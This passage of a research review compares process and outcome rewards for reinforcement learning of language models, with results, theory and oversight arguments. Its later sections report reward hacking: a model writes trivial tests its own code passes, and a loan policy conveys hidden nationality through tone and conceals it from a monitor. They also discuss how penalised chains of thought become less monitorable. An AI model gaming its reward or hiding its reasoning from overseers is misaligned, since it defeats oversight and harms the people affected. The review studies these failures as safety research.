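| *Save the Good Prefix* | Qwen3-4B-Base, eight test sets | 33.7 | 31.8 (average score mixed with outcome) | 35.4 |
| *VeriGate* | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, six test sets | 24.8 | 21.7 (step scores on every problem, no checks) | 27.8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the simpler use of step scores did worse than outcome rewards alone, so the safeguards matter at least as much as the scores. The exception is *PRPO*, which beat the simple average by only two problems and PURE by only one.

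Gains were often smaller or less consistent for larger policies. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored higher than an outcome-only run on MATH500 (81.5% vs. 77.3%) but lower on AMC23 (57.0% vs. 66.0%). *PRPO* gained 2.2 points on MATH500, and Liu and colleagues' method gained 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter policy. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12% for VeriGate, but these are averages of relative gains. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger one. With the smaller policy, Dr. GRPO, another outcome-only method, reached 26.6%, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

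*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines step scores into feedback on the whole solution, using an attention mechanism to emphasize important steps. It reports 36.7% on AIME 2024 (11 of 30 problems) after training on 11,000 examples for $38, compared with baselines that used more than 40,000 examples and cost over $1,000. This suggests the method is cheap, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step scores.

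PROGRS, VeriGate and Liu and colleagues' method all use checked outcomes to decide when or how strongly the PRM affects training. But on problems where every solution is wrong, the PRM provides the only training signal. These are often the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness least well. The methods' reliance on checked outcomes suggests that a learned step reward isn't safe to maximize on its own. It also means they need reference answers, so they can't be used in subjects where outcomes are hard to check, which is where step rewards would be most valuable.

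### Training without checks

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, a policy can't raise its total reward by adding steps, because each step's reward is zero or negative. The reward model estimates hₜ, the probability that step t makes a mistake that rules out a right answer, assuming no earlier step did. The step's reward is log(1 − hₜ), and the sum of these rewards is the log of the predicted probability that the whole solution succeeds. If three steps each have an h of 0.1, that probability is 0.73. Adding ten padding steps with an h of 0.01 each would lower it to 0.66.

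In the paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% accuracy on six test sets after reinforcement learning with these rewards and no outcome checks. It averaged 43.7% with outcome checks alone, 36.9% with an ordinary PRM, and 49.7% with the new rewards and outcome checks combined. The repetition seen with the other PRMs didn't appear.

About two thirds of the lead over checked outcomes comes from six problems in the two AIME sets. Adding checks lowered the AIME 2024 score from 43.3% to 33.3%, which suggests these small tests are noisy. PURE's runs without checks also looked healthy until they collapsed, so longer training would be a stronger test. The reward model still depends on reference answers, because it was trained on Math-Shepherd's outcome and step labels.

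## Do process rewards beat outcome rewards in reinforcement learning?

In several reported experiments, step rewards trained a better policy than outcome rewards did, but few of the comparisons are fair. Both runs should start from the same model, train on the same problems and use the same amount of computation, including the computation for labeling, which is easy to overlook because it happens before training. Labeling the GSM8K part of Math-Shepherd's dataset took roughly 6 million rollouts (170,000 solutions of about 4.5 steps, with eight rollouts per step). A small GRPO run on GSM8K, with 580 updates, 64 problems per update and five solutions per problem, generates about 186,000 solutions. Even if a rollout is only half as long as a full solution, the labeling took as much generation as 16 such runs. A developer can reuse the labels later, but someone training a single policy might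 do better to use that computation for more outcome training.

The choice of outcome baseline matters even more. A policy can learn to exploit an ORM's mistakes, whereas a checked outcome reward is rarely wrong about the final answer. Rollout labels require reference answers, so anyone who can produce them can also use a checked outcome reward with almost no extra work. For reinforcement learning, training a PRM on rollout labels is therefore worthwhile only if the PRM beats the checked reward, not just an ORM.

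### Early comparisons with trained outcome models

Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained two policies with PPO. One received the PRM's score at the end of each step, and the other received an ORM's score at the end of the solution. Both reward models used Mistral-7B as their base model. A third method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, sampled eight solutions per question and trained the policy on the accepted ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer per problem.

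| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with the ORM | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with the PRM | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

The PRM did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but PPO with the ORM achieved 61% to 67% of the PRM's gain over the starting model. Each lead is less than twice its standard error if one treats the two test results as independent. Chance is a less likely explanation because the PRM led every time, but the results aren't four separate confirmations, since both policies learned from the same pair of reward models.

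The experiment does not include a PPO run with an outcome reward based on checking the final answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the closest substitute, but it trains on one batch of samples and never draws new ones from the improved policy. Peiyi Wang and colleagues also suspect it helped little because their starting models had already been trained on MetaMath, which contains similar augmented data.

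Other early results were mixed. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) also compared ORMs with PRMs and found that PRM rewards improved accuracy on GSM8K but unexpectedly reduced it on MATH. Performance depended critically on how the method combined step scores into a reward. That fits the later finding that summing step scores encourages padding. Padding could do more harm on MATH because its solutions are longer.

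*DeepSeekMath* compared the two versions of GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, using trained reward models for both. The version with step scores did better than the version with a single score per solution. Uesato and colleagues, who used human step labels, had earlier found almost no difference between ORM and PRM rewards. These early studies suggest that step scores can make a learned reward somewhat better, but they don't compare learned rewards with simply checking the answer.

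### Why DeepSeek-R1 used checked outcomes

Rewarding checked outcomes became the standard choice for mathematics and code after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek described in 2025. They listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct, since automatic labels might not be good enough and human labeling doesn't scale. They also argued that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra resources and complicates training.

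Guo and colleagues considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search, but not beneficial enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the added computation. They drew on engineering experience and reported no measured comparison between the two kinds of reward. They also cautioned that their failures didn't prove the approach unworkable.

The objection about reward hacking has held up best, because many later methods needed checked outcomes to stay stable. The objection about defining steps seems weaker for short mathematical solutions, since OmegaPRM worked with steps that began and ended mid-sentence. But PRMs trained to reject everything after the first error are poorly suited to DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning, which often rechecks and corrects earlier steps.

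Another argument against a separate PRM is that outcome training may already teach a model to judge steps. QwQ-32B, which the Qwen team trained largely on checked answers and test results, was better at finding errors in ProcessBench than any of the PRMs compared with it. This shows that a model can learn to judge steps well without a dedicated set of step labels, although the ability may have come from the large amount of mathematics in its earlier training data rather than from outcome training.

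GRPO also gives some credit to individual steps, because solutions that share an opening act as rollouts from it. Suppose two of four solutions begin with step A and both succeed, while the other two begin with step B and only one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each successful solution gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failed one gets −1.73. Step A gets an average advantage of +0.58 and step B an average of −0.58, so the update favors A. This works only where solutions share text, and long solutions soon diverge.

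### Do final rewards contain enough information?

Ten step rewards seem to contain much more information than their total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the difference matters less than one might expect in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of solutions from an earlier policy and can't collect more. Under process supervision, the learner sees a reward for every step. Under outcome supervision, it sees only the sum. Their method turns the second kind of data into the first:

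1. Split the solutions into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a function that gives each step a reward, so that the rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to the known total.
3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Run any offline algorithm that needs step rewards.

For any policy π, let J(π) be its true expected reward and Ĵ(π) its expected reward according to the fitted function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error satisfies

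|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data, and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which π is more likely than the earlier policy to reach a given state and take a given step there.

Offline algorithms that see the reward for every step also need more data as C grows, so outcome supervision adds only a factor polynomial in H, the number of steps. That factor could still be large in practice. To keep the error bound fixed, n has to grow with H³, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data.

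The surprising part of the proof is that the fitted step rewards can be wrong without misleading the learner. Suppose every solution passes through the same intermediate result. Routes A and B lead to it, and routes C and D lead from it to the end. Let e be the error in the fitted reward for each route. If the fitted totals are right for all four combinations, then

e_A + e_C = e_A + e_D = e_B + e_C = e_B + e_D = 0

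It follows that e_A = e_B and e_C = e_D = −e_A. The function may give the first half of each solution too much credit and the second half too little, but the error is the same size on every route. The total is therefore still correct for a new policy that always combines A with D.

Jia and colleagues extend this argument to every state that the earlier policy visits often. If the errors before such a state varied widely, the totals of the solutions passing through it would vary too, and the fit would be poor. States where the errors do not cancel must therefore be rare in the data, and C limits how much more often the new policy can visit them.

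The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the solutions are independent samples. It also requires the *Markov property*, which means that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on the steps that led to it. A language model's state is normally the whole text so far, so two different routes never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that, in that case, covering individual steps amounts to covering whole solutions.

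The effect on C can be large. Suppose the earlier policy chose evenly between two options at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes the better one. If the routes merge after every step, C is 2. If they never merge, C is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. C increases by the same amount under process supervision, so the equivalence still holds, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be much use in predicting how either method will perform.

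The theorem also doesn't settle whether rollout labels are useful, because it covers only step rewards that are true components of the total reward, and rollout labels aren't. If the only true reward is 1 for a correct final answer, every earlier step has a true reward of 0, and the two datasets contain the same information.

### When the policy collects new data

The equivalence can fail in online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new solutions as it learns. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem whose reward depends on d unknown parameters. Known algorithms that receive a reward for each step need a number of samples that grows roughly with d², but any algorithm that receives only the total reward needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

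This is a worst case. Fan Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that fits the reward and value functions together and learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable coverage and modeling conditions. They prove that fitting the reward function first can fail completely, because the resulting policy may keep visiting states where it learns nothing that would correct the reward. PRM training usually does fit the reward model first and then trains a policy against it. The proof doesn't cover PRMs trained on rollouts, but it gives another reason to keep updating the reward.

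*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller gap between the two kinds of supervision. With only an outcome label, the learner has to find the wrong step among n possible locations, while step labels reveal it. The paper concludes that outcome supervision needs on the order of n / log n times as many examples, and gives this factor as 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. These figures equal n / ln n, although the theory does not determine the constant factor. The paper also describes the 6.7 as an experimental measurement.

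A sevenfold gap in data is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which allows polynomial factors. The gap is large enough to matter to a developer, but it is measured in labeled examples, and a step-labeled example takes more computation to produce. Even with binary search, labeling a 20-step solution takes dozens of rollouts.

### Rewarding values or changes in value

Jia and colleagues also analyze step rewards that come from rollouts. Let μ be any fixed policy, such as the completer, and let A^μ be the advantage of a step for that policy. A standard identity gives

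J(π) − J(μ) = expected sum of A^μ over the steps that π takes

J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so the policy that earns the most total advantage also earns the most true reward, even if μ is weak. Rewarding the value of each prefix doesn't guarantee this, as an invented example shows. A completer chooses equally often between first steps X and Y. After X, it always has a 0.8 chance of success. After Y, it chooses equally often between a next step that always succeeds and one that always fails, so Y has a value of 0.5. The completer's initial chance of success is therefore 0.65.

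| Best solution starting with | Values of its two steps | Sum of values | Sum of advantages | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | +0.15 | 80% |
| Y | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.5 | +0.35 | 100% |

A policy that maximizes the sum of values starts with X, although starting with Y could solve the problem every time. Advantages reward the right choice because the good step after Y earns +0.5. Jia and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd as an example of using values and the process advantage verifiers of Setlur and colleagues as an example of using advantages.

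If the step rewards are exact advantages, the best policy is the same as with outcome rewards alone. They can help the policy learn faster, but they can't make a better final policy possible. Inexact step rewards can make the final policy worse. The upper bound on this loss grows with the number of steps and with the PRM's error, measured on data that covers anything the policy might do. The PRM's error can be much lower on solutions like those in its training set, especially once training pushes the policy toward solutions that the PRM scores too highly.

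### Step rewards in a small language model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report the largest lead for process rewards over rewards for checked final answers, in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and changed only the reward. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The process reward was the share of the solution's steps whose calculation matched one in GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

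| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

Process rewards alone led by ten points, far more than the sampling error from 1,319 test questions. But each figure comes from a single training run, and Palandye and colleagues warn that the lead is only indicative. In the SAPO experiments, outcome-only GRPO reached 46.2% with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 7.5 points below the outcome-only result here, so differences in training setup can evidently matter almost as much as the reward.

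Giving the process reward a small weight produced worse results than leaving it out. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the process and outcome rewards conflicted, though chance could also explain one low result. The nominal weights are also a misleading measure of how much the process reward affects training. When all five solutions are wrong, they differ only in their process rewards, and GRPO's normalization cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1.

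The policy trained on process rewards alone also wrote worse reasoning by the study's measures. On 45 test questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome training and 56% before any training. Its solutions differed in length from the reference solutions by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 after outcome training. The abstract states the opposite on both points. Combining the two rewards, with a weight of 0.9 on the process reward, gave the best reasoning, with 60% of solutions well formed. Training the policy to match the numbers in a reference solution apparently taught it to produce useful calculations but not to connect them.

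The step signal in this experiment comes from human-written solutions, so the experiment doesn't test machine-made labels. These solutions also give the process-trained policy information that the outcome-trained policy doesn't receive. The last calculation in a human-written solution usually produces the final answer, so the process reward includes part of the outcome reward.

### Reasoning traces in synthetic stories

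Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, generated their own problems to avoid relying on human solutions. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on artificial stories about people and objects, using four kinds of problem. In deductive problems, the model follows events forward to work out, for example, who owns a ball at the end. In abductive problems, the story omits an event or initial fact, and the model must reason backward to recover it. The other two kinds concern family relations.

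The program that generates each story also produces a correct reasoning trace. If the final answer is right, the reward is

R = λP + (1 − λ)

where P is 1 if the model's whole trace matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer gets no reward. With the default λ of 0.8, a right answer earns 1 with a matching trace and 0.2 without one.

The study varied λ, the weight on the process reward, from 0 to 1 for two mixtures of training problems. At λ = 0, where only the answer is rewarded, models trained on either mixture did worse on abductive problems than the starting model. Raising λ to 0.2 reversed this drop. Performance on deductive problems was best at λ = 0.8.

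The drop may partly reflect how Zhu and colleagues score solutions. They count a solution as correct only if both its answer and its trace match, so their test measures the same thing that the process reward encourages. A policy trained on answers alone could find more of the missing events and still score lower if it stopped writing out every intermediate state in the expected form. Reporting answer accuracy separately for each λ would show whether that happened.

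The process signal is also a single check of the whole trace, so it doesn't identify which step was wrong. The experiment shows that rewarding correct reasoning can preserve it, but doesn't measure the benefit of scoring individual steps. It also doesn't involve rollouts, a judge or a trained PRM. Each setting had one training run, and Zhu and colleagues caution against treating differences of a few points as reliable. Their larger models, with up to 1.02 billion parameters, used only the default reward.

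### Why the results differ

The table lists these experiments with three earlier ones that compared step rewards with rewards based on checked outcomes. The leads are in percentage points and aren't directly comparable because the policies and test sets differ.

| Study | Source of the step signal | Outcome baseline | Result with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peiyi Wang and colleagues | PRM trained on rollout labels | Trained ORM | 0.8 to 2.4 points ahead |
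| *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* | PRM | Trained ORM | Gain on GSM8K, loss on MATH |
| *DeepSeekMath* | PRM | Trained reward model | Ahead |
| Cui and colleagues (PRIME) | Reward model trained on final answers | Checked outcomes | 4.1 points ahead when combined with outcomes |
| Cheng and colleagues (PURE) | PRM trained on human labels | Checked outcomes | 0.3 points behind to 1.8 ahead, with later collapses |
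| *Linking Process to Outcome* | Reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels | Checked outcomes | 4.8 points ahead |
| Palandye and colleagues | Match with human-written steps | Checked outcomes | 10 points ahead |
| Zhu and colleagues | Match with a generated trace | Checked outcomes | Prevented a decline on abductive problems |

Part of the disagreement comes from how much new information the step signal contains. Reference solutions show the policy how to solve problems it can't yet solve. Rollout labels come from the same reference answers as the outcome reward, so they add no new facts about the problems. They use extra computation to estimate which steps helped, so they should produce a smaller gain, mainly by speeding up learning.

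The clearest results for step rewards concern training speed. Process advantage verifiers, PRIME and PURE all matched outcome training with fewer than half as many training samples or steps. If both runs stop after a fixed number of updates, the faster method has higher accuracy even if the other would have caught up, so the comparison can't distinguish faster learning from higher final accuracy.

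The policy's initial ability matters too. If it solves a problem 5% of the time and writes five solutions, all five are wrong in 77% of cases, and only step rewards can rank them. That may be why step rewards often help small policies most. Generating 32 solutions instead of five also helps, because it cuts the chance that all are wrong to 19%. This takes only 27 extra solutions, while labeling every step of five four-step solutions with eight rollouts per step takes 160 rollouts. Labeling may still be the better use of compute because a trained PRM can be reused across many problems and runs, but a fair test would give the outcome-trained policy the same amount of compute for extra attempts.

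## Do machine-made step labels keep the oversight benefits of process supervision?

Early advocates of process supervision wanted it to improve oversight as well as accuracy. They argued that a model is easier to oversee if people reward it for sound reasoning than if they reward it for good results. They mostly had human judgments of the steps in mind, so the argument may not apply to machine-made labels.

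### The original case

Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022) explains why their research organization, Ought, adopted process supervision. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted to supervise AI in the same way, by dividing long tasks into short ones that people can judge separately. This would help with tasks whose outcomes arrive too late or never, such as forecasting a policy's effects decades ahead. The system would also have no outcome measure to game.

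Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. An assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction might steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences can't raise the reward for the action that caused it. But process feedback requires raters who understand the task. A program can score a computer chip's layout by its area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

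Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, which should keep it interpretable. They also say process supervision has a negative "alignment tax", the performance lost by making a system safer, because step labels improved answer selection. But they didn't train a policy on the step scores, so they couldn't test whether its reasoning would stay interpretable under that training.

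These arguments combine three claims:

- Someone trustworthy checks the reasoning itself.
- The model earns no reward for a step merely because the step works.
- The reasoning stays readable to people.

Human labels don't guarantee all of this either. Lightman and colleagues' annotators saw the correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues, whose annotators saw a full reference solution, point out that a person rating a step may just judge it by its outcome. Still, a person who knows the answer can reject a bad argument for it.

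### A step that works without a reason

Two nonnegative numbers x and y add up to 10. What is the largest possible value of xy? Suppose a policy answers:

1. Swapping x and y doesn't change xy.
2. So xy is largest when x = y = 5.
3. The largest value is 25.

The answer is right, but the second step doesn't follow from the first. Swapping x and y doesn't change x² + y² either, yet x = y = 5 gives the smallest value of that sum, 50. Its largest value is 100, when one number is 0. Suppose the completer knows this kind of problem well and all eight rollouts from every step reach 25.

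| Label | Verdict on step 2 | Who reads the step | Role of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Wrong, if the annotator expects a reason | A person | At most a hint |
| Rollout | Correct | Only the completer, which doesn't grade it | Determines the label |
| Judge | Wrong or correct, depending on the judge | A language model | None, unless the prompt includes it |
| Consensus | Dropped, or kept as correct | A language model | Can overrule the judge's objection |

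The first two claims do not hold for rollout labels. Step 2 is labeled by whether rollouts from it reach the reference answer, and nobody checks whether the step follows from the previous one. Uesato and colleagues say that a policy that maximizes their ORM's score at each step maximizes the estimated chance of eventually reaching the right answer. A PRM trained on rollout labels estimates the same kind of quantity, so it is closer to their outcome supervision than to their process supervision. Because rollout labels require a reference answer, they also can't be used for the tasks without known outcomes that Ought cared about.

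Rollout labels do penalize steps that lower the chance of success. If the policy used the same shortcut to maximize x² + y², it would get the wrong answer, 50, and most rollouts from that step would probably fail. Over many problems, a shortcut that often fails gets low labels. This protects fairly well against bad shortcuts in mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely than elsewhere.

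In other settings, bad behavior can improve the measured outcome. If manipulating a user raises their satisfaction rating, a rollout label will count the manipulation as a good step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when an agent carries out a task through a series of actions, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so its quality has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Outcome-based step labels are therefore spreading to tasks where they are least able to replace human judgment.

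Rollout labels do little to make reasoning readable either. One of Uesato and colleagues' policies, trained only on final answers, had to count the masks a character uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12. A completer could easily reach 12 from that line, so a rollout label could still mark the step as correct.

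A judge reads the argument and can do so without seeing the outcome. Some judges are given the reference answer, as in AURORA, and seeing that 25 is correct might make a judge more likely to accept step 2. The larger problem is that the judge itself must now be trustworthy. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that learned step judges are opaque and can be gamed, which brings back problems that checking outcomes had removed. It proposes replacing them with programs that check each step against the declared input and output types of the operation it uses. Such a check could confirm that step 2 produces two numbers, but probably not that they maximize the product.

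A less obvious weakness of consensus filtering is that it can't label a step wrong if rollouts from that step always succeed. The PRM is therefore never trained on step 2 as an error, even if the judge marks it wrong. The Qwen team's PRMs, trained on consensus-filtered labels, still find more than half of the errors in solutions with right answers, presumably because they generalize from similar errors that did cause rollouts to fail.

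*Dyve* (2025) applies consensus filtering to OmegaPRM's search. DeepSeek-V3 checks the first errors the search finds, and the final dataset has 117,000 examples. Since both labelers are machines, their agreement doesn't mean a person has endorsed the labels.

### Auditing the judge

People can't check every step that a strong model writes, but they can check a sample of a judge's labels, much as Lightman and colleagues did with human annotators. Candidates labeled 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. In each of ten rounds of labeling, the researchers then mixed in 10 to 20 problems with known errors and removed annotators whose labeling quality had dropped too far. A developer could apply the same procedure to a judge.

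The samples can be small. If people check 300 randomly chosen steps that the judge approved and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its approvals are wrong. Estimating a miss rate of around 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460 flawed steps.

But reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward mistakes that the judge approves. If only one in 1,000 approved steps contains an exploitable mistake at first, a sample of 300 approved steps will miss it 74% of the time, and the policy may later make that mistake constantly. The audit therefore has to continue during training and should include the current policy's highest-scoring solutions. It also depends on people being able to find the errors, which even ProcessBench's experts struggled to do on olympiad problems.

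Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that process supervision will require better human understanding, and they suggest using AI to help, for example through debate, in which models argue opposing sides to a human judge. A model that explains its objections to a person could help in this way, but not if its labels go straight into a training set without anyone reviewing them.

There is also some evidence that a machine can pass on human standards. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM, trained on human labels, to grade whole solutions as right or wrong. Small ORMs trained on these grades picked better answers than ORMs trained on grades that came from checking only the final answer. They attribute this to the PRM being better at grading solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Most of the judges in later work are general-purpose models without this direct link to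 human step labels.

### Approval without outcomes

A trustworthy judge isn't enough if later rewards can still influence earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy chooses an action a in state s to maximize

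r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, which used the same scores but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success, Gemini earned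 less reward but wrote better code.

Both runs had step-level rewards, so step-level rewards alone don't prevent this kind of hacking. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a policy trained on both step and outcome rewards learns a process that looks good and scores well, which can make a bad process harder to detect. The warning applies to most PRM training with GRPO, because the scores of later steps count toward the reward for earlier ones, and the reward often includes a check of the outcome.

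A second experiment tested rollouts more directly. The policy rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, nationality had no such effect.

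Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the overseer's approval with rollouts. A frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the result became the reward for the rewriting step. The policy again conveyed nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to it. This is essentially Math-Shepherd's procedure with a loan decision in place of a final answer. Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd among the automatic labeling methods that are incompatible with MONA, which requires that approval not depend on observing an action's consequences.

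In MONA, safety depends on how the overseer estimates a step's value. The overseer is allowed to predict that a step will help, but not to try it out and reward whatever succeeds. This distinction differs from the one between correctness and value, because approval can itself estimate value. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value under an optimal policy.

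They rank the overseer's own predictions as the safest source of approval, followed by the predictions of a more powerful predictor. Letting the AI finish the task in a simulator ranks much lower and loses most of the benefits. Rollouts from the current policy, as in VinePPO, resemble the simulator approach. A judge that doesn't know the answer is closer to the more powerful predictor, which can also be risky. In the loan task, such a predictor might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the policy is cheating. It is therefore probably safer to ask a judge whether a step follows from the previous ones than whether it will succeed.

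The danger is smaller in mathematics because a written solution can't change the reference answer. MONA doesn't stop a policy from cheating in a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected test outputs. It can also prevent the policy from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it for systems much more capable than those of early 2025, and did not recommend it for the systems of that time.

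### When rewarding the reasoning makes it less informative

There is also a safety argument against scoring a model's reasoning at all. Many models write a long *chain of thought* before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more *monitorable* if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it omits it. A model rewarded for good-looking reasoning might learn to hide that intention and cheat anyway. Overseers could still read its reasoning, but it would reveal less about what the model was doing.

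For this reason, OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that automated graders accidentally saw the chains of thought of some OpenAI models during training. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure on the chains of thought would cause a loss. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that reviewed the analysis, mostly agreed with it. These accidents are only weak evidence about PRMs, which score the reasoning deliberately and at every step.

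In the loan experiment, a monitor penalized the policy for mentioning nationality and the policy hid it, which seems to support the worry. But in one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the policy for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. Pressure from outcomes can therefore produce hidden reasoning even when open reasoning isn't penalized, and keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough to keep it informative.

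Rollout labels have an advantage over judge labels when they reward the policy directly, as in VinePPO. No model grades the text of the reasoning, so the policy has no incentive to make it look good. A judge can catch an unjustified step, but it also gives the policy an incentive to write reasoning that looks good to it. A PRM creates the same kind of incentive, whether it was trained on rollout labels or judge labels.

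How much this matters depends on what the written steps are for. To check a proof, a reader only needs the argument to be valid, however the model found it, but looking for signs of cheating requires text that reflects what the model is doing. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent the network's internal reasoning. The match needn't be perfect, though. In OpenAI's example, a monitor can still follow a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4.

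If a model writes a private chain of thought and then a separate solution, a developer could score only the steps of the solution. This would check the solution while putting less pressure on the model to make its chain of thought look good. Some pressure might remain, because the same network writes both, and training it on solutions could also change how it writes its chain of thought.
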